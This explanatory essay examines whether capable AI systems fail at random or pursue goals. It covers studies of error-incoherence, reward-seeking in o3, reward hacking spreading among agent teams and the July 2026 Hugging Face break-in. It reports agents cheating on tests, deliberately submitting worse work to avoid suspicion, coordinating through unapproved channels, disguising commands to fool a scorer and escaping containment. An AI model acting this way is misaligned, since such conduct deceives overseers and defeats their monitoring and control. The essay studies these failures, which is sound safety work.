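Success can also be checked on several routes to power. Trying a stolen password shows whether it works, and a bank balance shows whether a fraud succeeded. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed no authority over any institution. Institutions may also give up power voluntarily, as Critch's companies do when they replace their managers with software that earns more. AI would then need to be good at the work people hire it for, but not at politics.

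The reply therefore makes the fourth premise less likely for present systems but does not refute it. How much less likely depends on whether AI's judgement on open-ended work keeps lagging behind its performance on checkable tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on open-ended work to remain hard to establish.

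## Whether capable systems fail at random or in pursuit of a goal

Even a very capable AI system will sometimes do things nobody wanted, and the danger depends partly on whether its failures have a pattern. Suppose an AI agent runs the pumps at a waterworks and gets one decision in a thousand wrong. If its errors are random, such as opening a valve too far one day and missing a tank another, engineers can protect the town with alarms and spare pumps, as they do against any unreliable part. If each error instead takes a little more of the plant out of the operators' control, the errors add up, and the agent may work around the alarms. Random failures resemble industrial accidents and fit the infrastructure view, while the existential-risk case predicts consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

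Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher now at Anthropic, pointed out that the usual fear about superintelligence assumes it would be "supercoherent", with everything it does serving one goal. He argued that humans, the smartest creatures around, are a "hot mess" of changing and conflicting objectives. To see whether this holds more widely, he had one group of people rank AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and another group rank them by coherence. Those ranked as smarter were generally ranked as less coherent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), who included Sohl-Dickstein, looked for the same pattern in AI models' errors by asking how much of the error is consistent and how much changes from one run to the next.

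### Splitting error into bias and variance

A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too heavy has *bias*. A scale that gives a different weight each time has *variance*. Statisticians can split the average squared error of either scale into these two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues run a model many times on the same questions and define its *error-incoherence* as

sum of the variance over all questions ÷ sum of the error over all questions

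The result lies between 0, when the model makes the same errors every time, and 1, when its errors are entirely inconsistent.

For example, suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks many times, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The first model always fails the same 20 tasks. The second fails each task on 20% of its attempts, so its average score on each task is 0.8. A perfect model would average 1, so the second model's squared bias on each task is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the variance of its scores is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

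| Illustrative model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same 20 tasks | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fails each task 20% of the time | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

Both models fail equally often, but running the second one again will usually fix a failure, and running the first one again never will.

For a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence equals the model's success rate. If the second model improves until it fails each task 2% of the time, its error-incoherence rises from 0.8 to 0.98. A high value can therefore simply mean that failures are rare.

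On multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version of error-incoherence that accounts for the model's confidence. The error is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Suppose a question has two options, and the model assigns the right one a probability of 90% in half its runs and 10% in the other half. Its error is 1.20, of which 0.51 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.42. A model that assigned the right answer 30% in every run would have the same error but an error-incoherence of 0.

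A value of 0 does not mean that the model has a goal. Robodebt's averaging program would have produced the same false debt each time it was run on the same student, and the ultrasound clinic quoted 1 in 20 to every couple. Most of the infrastructure view's best cases are consistent errors of this kind. So the view does not depend on AI failing at random, though random failure would count against the rival view.

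### Longer tasks, larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. They used hard science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and SWE-bench tasks, in which an agent repairs faults in real software and automatic tests check the repair. They also asked safety questions, some about disconnecting the model. They normally ran each model at least 30 times per question.

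In all these settings, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time to one question about being disconnected, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed goal of staying switched on. Some of these safety questions were open-ended and had no correct answer to measure bias against, so Hägele and colleagues measured only how much the answers to them differed.

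Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each GPQA question at the median length. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split runs by the number of actions. But when they used the companies' own settings to make models reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Length itself may therefore not be the cause. A model that gets lost in a problem will probably both write more and answer more erratically.

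Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the latter trend noisy. Error-incoherence can rise as a model improves if bias shrinks faster than variance. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.05 of each, the error falls from 0.30 to 0.10 while error-incoherence rises from 0.33 to 0.5.

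This was clearest in a toy experiment. Researchers wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a valley-shaped mathematical function by taking downhill steps of fixed length, and trained small models of various sizes to imitate it. Each model learned to predict the next step from the current position, then had to find its way down using its own predictions. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned to head for the lowest point sooner than they learned to do so consistently.

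Averaging several runs, which is called *ensembling*, made errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. If the 100 tasks in the table were two-option questions, averaging four runs of the second model would reduce its variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and its error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. With 32 runs, error-incoherence would be 0.11. Repeated runs are thus an easy way to get a sort of error bar, which Jordan complains that language models lack, but it does not reveal mistakes that the model makes every time.

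### From test errors to future risk

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues took their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing goals it was not trained to have. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the finding about longer tasks but rejects most of the conclusions the paper draws from it. It argues that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, the share of error that comes from variance, which the paper calls "incoherence", fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The post also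 objects that ordinary readers will take "incoherence" to mean muddled thinking, when the paper measures only this share.

One of the paper's authors conceded in the comments on the post that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence, and suggested the term "cross-sample error-consistency". The paper now uses "error-incoherence". Another author apologised for the hasty blog post and revised it, but defended the paper, noting that two of its three comparisons show error-incoherence rising with intelligence. Those two are the opinion survey and the toy experiment, so the paper gives little reason to think that greater capability by itself makes the errors of actual language models more random. The second author replied that the effect of task length is still robust, and that smarter models will do longer tasks.

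He also expects measured trends to predict superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because much recent AI progress came from trends that held from small models to large ones. That is reasonable, but the measure misses something that no amount of data would reveal.

Rare but purposeful misbehaviour counts as variance until researchers know what triggers it. Suppose an AI bookkeeper does the same job 1,000 times and moves money to its own account in exactly the 10 runs where the audit log happens to be off. Over all the runs it fails 1% of the time, so its error-incoherence is 0.99 and its thefts look like random slips. If researchers sort the runs by whether the log was on, they find that the bookkeeper fails every time the log is off and never when it is on, so its error-incoherence is 0.

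The critique contains a similar objection, that there is no clear reason to be reassured by a model whose error is tiny and almost all variance. The author answered that such a model's bad behaviour would at least be less likely to serve the same end across copies and over time. He added that a deceptive schemer's behaviour would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people don't want. Neither answer covers the bookkeeper, whose thefts all serve the same end. A system that behaves perfectly until it has a real opportunity to take power makes no errors in tests, so there is no test error to divide into bias and variance.

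Critics also doubt that inconsistency makes a powerful system safe. A comment in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that humans sabotage themselves all the time and still decide what happens to gorillas. Inconsistency would protect people most if a takeover needed years of steady effort, and least if a system were so much more capable than people that it could succeed while wasting most of its effort.

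The tested models also date from more than a year before METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours. One commenter on the critique asked how agents could be getting less coherent when companies compete over how long their agents stay on task. The paper's author replied that companies are reducing total error without trying to change how much of it is variance. Both points are sound. By MIRI's argument about persistence, an agent has to pursue a goal steadily to finish a 27-hour job, and error-incoherence describes only how its runs go wrong.

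Future training may also remove much of the randomness. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent often cannot average several attempts in the real world, because it cannot undo its actions. But it can draft several plans and compare them before it acts, and companies have strong commercial reasons to train it to do so. Averaging removes variance but leaves bias, so a model that got better at correcting itself this way would make fewer errors, and a larger share of them would be consistent.

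Hägele and colleagues also argue that language models are not naturally optimisers (systems that steer towards a fixed target), because hardly any possible systems of this type are. The critique quotes Claude's answer that hardly any of them write grammatical English either. The author agreed, and said the point is that developers have to work to produce every such property. But developers are already working hard on agents that reach their targets, so this argument gives little reason to expect that AI systems will have the right goals before they pursue goals steadily.

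Their own conclusion is less comforting than the poetry example. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = deviation from the training objective + deviation of that objective from what developers intended

These two parts correspond roughly to failures of inner and outer alignment. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which they thought the second part was negligible, because the rewarded answer was also the right one. They worry that the second part would come to dominate if the objective were badly chosen, because growing capability shrinks both the variance and the first part. The boat-racing program had this problem, and a more capable version would only have become better at driving in circles. They therefore conclude that research on badly specified goals and *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, becomes relatively more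 important. If they are right, their results weaken the case for MIRI's emphasis on goals that arise in training by accident, but not the concern about goals that developers reward by mistake.

### Models that try to please the grader

Most AI agents learn through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called a *grader* scores their attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for models that aim at the score. The paper calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot detect this, because a model that aims to do the task and one that aims at the score will act alike as long as the grader scores correctly, as with the customer service agents that aimed at satisfied customers or at thank-yous.

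Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, therefore changed what models believed. For a test of coding style, they made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers style A and users who prefer style B. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

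gap = R(grader wants A, users want B) − R(grader wants B, users want A)

where R is the share of runs in which a model used style A. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. They did not simply state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and act the part.

The documents had to describe two parties with opposing preferences. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law preferred a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. With two opposed parties, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

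They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. One test forced the model to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one.

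Across 14 coding tests, the late versions also favoured the grader's style over that of users or OpenAI's leadership more strongly than the early versions did. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and European law, so the models had not just become more obedient to whatever they read. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by 33 points, and a version of it trained to cheat on tests did so by 86.

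These results also show how a consistent tendency can look like randomness. Suppose a single model produced all of the late version's runs, half of them under each belief about its grader, and that a broken promise counts as an error. The model would break its promise 48% of the time, and its error-incoherence would be 0.52. Sorting the runs by belief lowers error-incoherence to 0.20, so most of the apparent inconsistency came from the model responding to what it thought would be rewarded.

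Other evidence points the same way. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that got hold of the correct answers without permission and then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly directed at performing well in training and tests.

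The o3 study is limited because the early version it tested had no safety training, unlike the models companies release, and the tests covered only coding tasks. The early version also kept its promises more often after reading either set of documents than before, probably because both sets made honesty more prominent. The one outside replication so far, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), did not find the effect. vigji ran it during a training course, using Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 may have had much less reinforcement learning than o3, or the effect may be particular to OpenAI's models. Researchers would need to test more models to tell how general the effect is.

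Even so, the study supports the second premise of the agentic case, that training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend, more strongly than anything in the hot mess paper counts against it. It provides less evidence about whether models will seek power. A model that aims for a high score may do no more than write code in the style its grader prefers. But Højmark and colleagues warn that nobody knows what such a model will do when no grader is present, and that in the extreme it might try to seize control of the scoring. A model might also seek approval only to protect some other objective, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict, and their measure cannot distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake.

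The findings of Hägele and Højmark are compatible because the two groups studied different situations. Hägele and colleagues tested hard questions on which the score and the developers' wishes agreed. Højmark and colleagues used tasks on which the score and the developers' wishes conflicted, and the model only had to choose between them. Similarly, a student may guess on the hard questions in an exam and still reliably write whatever the examiner likes to read.

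### Why such habits spread in training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could use it to measure the training pressures behind these changes and test arguments they have so far had mostly in words. Teun van der Weij led the team of seven researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

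*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average = covariance of reward and trait ÷ average reward

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to earn more. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, and in 20 of them it thinks about what the grader will check. Those 20 earn 0.7 points on average and the other 80 earn 0.5. The covariance is 0.032 and the average reward is 0.54, so if training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share with the trait rises by about 6 points, from 20% to 26%. After ten such rounds it would be about 88%. The trait spreads because it goes along with better scores, even though the grader never rewards the trait itself. Real training does not copy answers in exact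 proportion to reward, but *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found that the equation tracked the spread of traits very well in a small simulation using a common training method.

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work in every task, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 training tasks. If all of them are boat races, a trick for boat races can be reinforced 1,000 times, as can the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the developer instead uses 100 different games with ten tasks each, the boat trick can be reinforced only ten times, while the general habit can still be reinforced 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking came to dominate if training was varied enough,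 even if it was very rare at the start.

If this is right, developers have a problem, because they usually add variety to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. Højmark and colleagues mention a program that learned to run to the right because the coin it was meant to collect was always there. Varying the coin's position would have taught it to look for the coin. But a model that works out what each new grader rewards will keep scoring well however varied the tasks are. These predictions are about training in general and may not hold for a particular model, as the failed replication on Olmo 3 shows.

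### Telling accidents from aims

To separate the two hypotheses, a test has to change a model's incentives and check whether its errors change too. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep costs down while processing 10,000 expense claims, and the agent gets 200 wrong. If the errors are random and underpaying is as easy as overpaying, about 100 will underpay staff, give or take 14, so 190 underpayments would show that the errors are not random.

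But that could still be an inference failure. The agent might be misreading a foreign currency sign, much as a pneumonia program that Højmark and colleagues describe learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. To find out, the company could convince a copy of the agent that the company wants to use up its budget before the end of the year. If the agent is misreading the sign, the copy will keep underpaying people, but if the agent was distorting claims to meet its target, the copy will start to overpay them.

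| What researchers do | Random failure | Consistent inference failure | Pursuit of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same case again | The error usually changes | The same error | The same error, if the agent still sees the same opportunity |
| Change what the agent believes it will gain | No change in direction | No change in direction | The errors change direction |
| Block one kind of error | That error stops | That error stops | The agent reaches the same result another way |

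Hägele and colleagues used only the first of these tests, which cannot distinguish a persistent mistake from a goal. Højmark and colleagues used the second. Researchers could combine them by measuring the gap on tasks of increasing length and in each new generation of models. As tasks get longer, the gap should stay small if capable systems fail mostly at random, and grow, as it did during o3's training, if they increasingly pursue goals of their own.

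Detecting rare behaviour takes far more runs than either study used for a single case. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, 30 runs have a 3% chance of catching it, and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance. Researchers can improve their chances by guessing which circumstances might lead the model to misbehave and testing those directly, as an auditor could test the bookkeeper by switching off the log.

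If a model recognises a test, it can change its behaviour and make the result unreliable. When Højmark and colleagues showed OpenAI's gpt-5.5 a conflict between a grader and users, it treated this as a test and submitted the code that users would want. Teaching a model beliefs through invented documents makes it less likely to recognise a test. Attempts to take power matter most to the existential-risk argument and are the hardest to test for, because nobody can safely give a model a real opportunity. Researchers can try to make a model believe it has one, but more capable models will probably be harder to fool.

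## Failures of groups of AI agents

The studies of inconsistent errors and of models that please their graders tested one model at a time, but companies increasingly have many agents working together. Anthropic's economic researchers report that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic's security researchers expect some institutions to mix people and AI, and others to consist only of agents, wherever agents are faster or cheaper.

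An AI agent in an institution is part of a decision system, so one event can be both a system failure and a case of misalignment. Suppose an agent at a drug company cannot finish a safety test on time and invents the result. The filing software marks the report as approved because every field has an entry, and forty other agents then rely on the report. An alignment researcher would focus on the invented result and an engineer on the approval, but the company has to deal with both.

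Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, compare this to an old debate in psychology about whether people's behaviour comes from their character or their situation. In simplified form, they describe a group of agents with two functions:

agent's next state = f(what it observes, what it receives from other agents)

what each agent receives = φ(the current states of all the agents)

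Here f represents the single model and φ represents the links between models. To find the cause of a failure, researchers can change either the model or the links and keep the other fixed. Three studies from October and November 2026 made such comparisons.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and predictions of each fixed in advance. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, the test for a program that adds two numbers might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions forbade code written to get around a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent fails the test or reports it, while a cheating agent adds a line that returns 5 whenever the inputs are 2 and 2.

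Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, 33% cheated, although the file was still empty. They cheated more because they were told, in one sentence of the team instructions, that the check accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone but read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who did not read it.

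Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file for three OpenAI models.

| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

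Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Changing either the model or the links changed the result, so both are part of the cause. The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere, because Vaid cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

An accepted cheat gives other agents both permission to cheat and a method. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the file marked the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. This fell to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat's author. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated, which suggests that agents can learn the method even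 from a rejected cheat.

Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. When a teammate posted a warning before the check had judged the cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the check had already accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and showed each agent the unlabelled code of six neighbours. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Across all the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. It is therefore unclear how long the habit lasts.

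Most of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task had a faulty test that no program could pass without cheating. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results are therefore strong evidence about how cheating spreads, but provide little evidence about how often it starts in ordinary work.

### Safety as nobody's job

Agents can also do harm by sticking to their instructions. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, all copies of the same model.

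The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, and the budget covered treatment for only 14 people.

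Teams of agents let more patients die than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's, which means about 16 more deaths among the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

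Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams wrote their own parts but ran the complete program on patient data less often. Those that noticed the program had missed cases were more likely to ignore them, excuse them or pass them on. The gap averaged 24 points across the models and shrank to 4 after accounting for whether anyone in a run had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviours statistically explain 84% of the gap.

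The labels behind that figure came from another Claude model, which the researchers had told beforehand how each run turned out. This could have influenced its labels, even though it had to quote evidence for them. The same behaviours also explained much less of the gap on the news task.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification raised the total gain to 32 points. Unlike the lead, the specification seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious, without making anyone test more.

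Here the cause lies mostly in the links between agents, since the model was the same in both arrangements and changing who was responsible removed most of the problem. As in the ultrasound clinic, nobody had the job of checking the whole. The model still contributes, because the gap varied so much between models. Shen, Zhu and colleagues had earlier found that groups of individually aligned agents can act in misaligned ways, for example by completing unethical tasks, but they did not determine why.

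### One agent for each user

Unlike the members of those teams, who shared an assignment, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) worked for different people and competed for the same resource. In 77 scenarios, the paper compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent.

One group of scenarios gave 4 to 16 researchers a shared computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent completed work worth 64% of what the best possible plan would have achieved. Teams whose members could message each other reached 30%, and teams that could not reached 7%. Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in teams of four took any action, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams had fewer active agents in total. Agents running on OpenAI's models and on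 Qwen instead interfered with other users' jobs, stopping or shrinking them without consent about four to seven times per run.

In another group of scenarios, several people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one of them had a particular request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent a message about the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading the message. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases without changes, 46% succeeded. With a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. Letting only a lead agent check out barely helped here (47%), although adding a lead improved every team that shared a computing budget.

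These failures come mainly from the links between agents, because agents that each serve their own user faithfully can still waste a shared budget. Some models add to the problem by repeatedly taking over other users' jobs, which Opus 5 never did. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the team runs on joint orders, according to a Claude judge whose verdicts nobody checked against human judgments. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that these claims caused the poor outcomes.

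The single agent saw every user's request, and the users honestly described how urgent their jobs were, an advantage it would often lack in practice. In a real laboratory, everyone has a reason to call their own job urgent, so Jordan's point about private information applies. A laboratory might do better to give each researcher a budget and let them trade than to trust one agent to rank their claims.

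### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI and two independent research groups published reports on the incident on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The basic facts are now largely undisputed, but people still disagree about what kind of event it was.

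Jordan, who blames bad engineering, told Cerf that chemical engineers would never allow explosions to see how badly things could go wrong. Chemical engineers do test how violently a reaction can run away, but they use a small sample in a strong vessel. By that standard, OpenAI's containment was too weak. Jordan added that "doomers" were delighted to turn the episode into a story about self-aware machines looking for a way to destroy humans. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep takes a similar view in Muncaster's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (2026), pointing out that people designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running after warning signs appeared.

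Jordan agreed with Cerf that "fear marketing" played some part, as did recent changes in the models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* rejects the stronger claim that the attack was a marketing stunt, because OpenAI lost control of its models and took several days to notice, and law enforcement became involved.

The misalignment interpretation does not depend on machines being self-aware. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) gives the personal view of Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found ways to communicate, and some 700 of them joined the attack. The agents already had a way to get the answers to their test, but believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that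 would help them fool the scorer, although Cotra had assumed that they wanted the answers. Their behavior was reward-seeking on a much larger scale than in the o3 experiments.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. They had read about a published version of the test, but OpenAI used its own, which made no such check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores. The agents had applied a fact about one scorer to another, as the geneticist did with the British figure. With better provenance for that fact, they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, though they would still have been willing to cheat.

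### Security lessons and alignment lessons

The security chapter of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents too, and recommends several barriers that fail independently, because agents may find one that is misconfigured.

The alignment chapter reports that cheating had become more common during training, which sometimes rewarded it. Agents rarely gave up, and they went further beyond what they were allowed to do the longer they worked. They had also learned in training to exchange messages through channels that OpenAI had not approved. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a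 solved one. Vaid's agents also had tasks that they could not pass honestly.

The last lesson in the alignment chapter is about the surrounding system. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later tested models with the instructions and software that customers get, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The result is preliminary, and customers run far more agents than researchers do. If the tendency fell from 1 run in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a million similar runs would still produce 100 attempts.

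OpenAI also found a failure among its staff. One team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July did not understand what was going on. OpenAI had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, and its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched such monitoring on for these tests. This supports Jordan's reading, because OpenAI had the knowledge and the tools but had not connected them. OpenAI concludes that such behaviour does not always fit neatly into traditional safety or security categories.

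### Whether the readings compete

The readings are compatible as explanations of the July attack, because it required both faults. A strong enough barrier would have stopped the agents however badly they behaved, and better-trained agents would have reported that they could not solve their tasks.

The links between agents made both faults worse. As an invented example, suppose 200 agents try to escape and each has a 1% chance of finding a gap in the barrier. If they work separately, about two get out on average. If they share what they find, a single gap lets all 200 out. The chance that at least one agent finds a gap is 87%, so about 173 get out on average. An engineer who tests a barrier only against single agents would miss this effect, as would an alignment researcher who measures only how often single agents try to escape.

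Some agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran it when another agent ordered it to. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents can be dangerous without pursuing one fixed goal everywhere. Something in a shared environment that leads one copy to misbehave may lead many to do so at the same time. High error-incoherence in single models is therefore less reassuring, because inconsistent agents can still misbehave together.

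### The next incident

Both readings predict more incidents, so another incident alone would not show which reading is better. Jordan told Cerf that there will be "other episodes". His account implies that these will occur where companies run careless experiments and will become rarer as engineering improves, even if models become more capable.

Cotra expects the incidents to change. Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Another jump of that size might lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and Cotra thought they would probably be capable of it within six months, by the end of February 2027. The 50% is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond, who distinguishes an AI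 that misbehaves, as in July, from a truly rogue one that has left its servers and is acting to evade human control.

Whether agents conceal their actions would be a better test of the two views than the number of incidents. In about 7% of the transcripts that Cotra's team studied, an agent disguised one command as another. The agents did this to fool the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. If agents in a later incident hide their actions from staff when they have no score to gain, Jordan's account will look incomplete. Cotra's forecast will look too pessimistic, at least for models of that generation, if incidents stop at companies that isolate and monitor their tests properly.

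According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs without permission. Models from two companies have now behaved this way, which makes it harder to blame one company's carelessness. But both cases occurred in security tests, where testers encourage models to attack things.

Anderson also suspects that rogue groups will tend to have ambitious goals, because agents with such goals are more likely to get stuck and look for help. The July group is mixed evidence for this, since its members did seek each other out when they were stuck but were only trying to get a good test result.

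### Which remedy each side would choose

Jordan's reading implies improving containment and giving somebody the authority to stop an experiment, while the misalignment reading implies changing how models are trained and delaying more capable ones until that training works. OpenAI took both approaches. It isolated its test environments more strictly, extended its monitoring and wrote clearer rules about who can halt a run. It also began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* still criticises OpenAI for considering the problem "mostly prosaic".

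One remedy can make another less effective. Vaid describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and catch cheating. When they also used the monitor's verdicts to train the model, it kept cheating under strong training pressure but stopped writing down its intention. A company that trains a model against its monitor may therefore lose the ability to detect cheating this way, which is a reason to keep some monitoring out of training.

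A similar conflict arises over how strictly agents should keep to their tasks. OpenAI is training its models to stay within their assignments because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm by going beyond theirs. But the sepsis programmers did harm by keeping to their assigned tasks while the complete program missed dying patients. Training that prevents the first kind of failure could make the second more common, unless whoever sets up the team also gives one member the job of watching the whole project and the authority to act.

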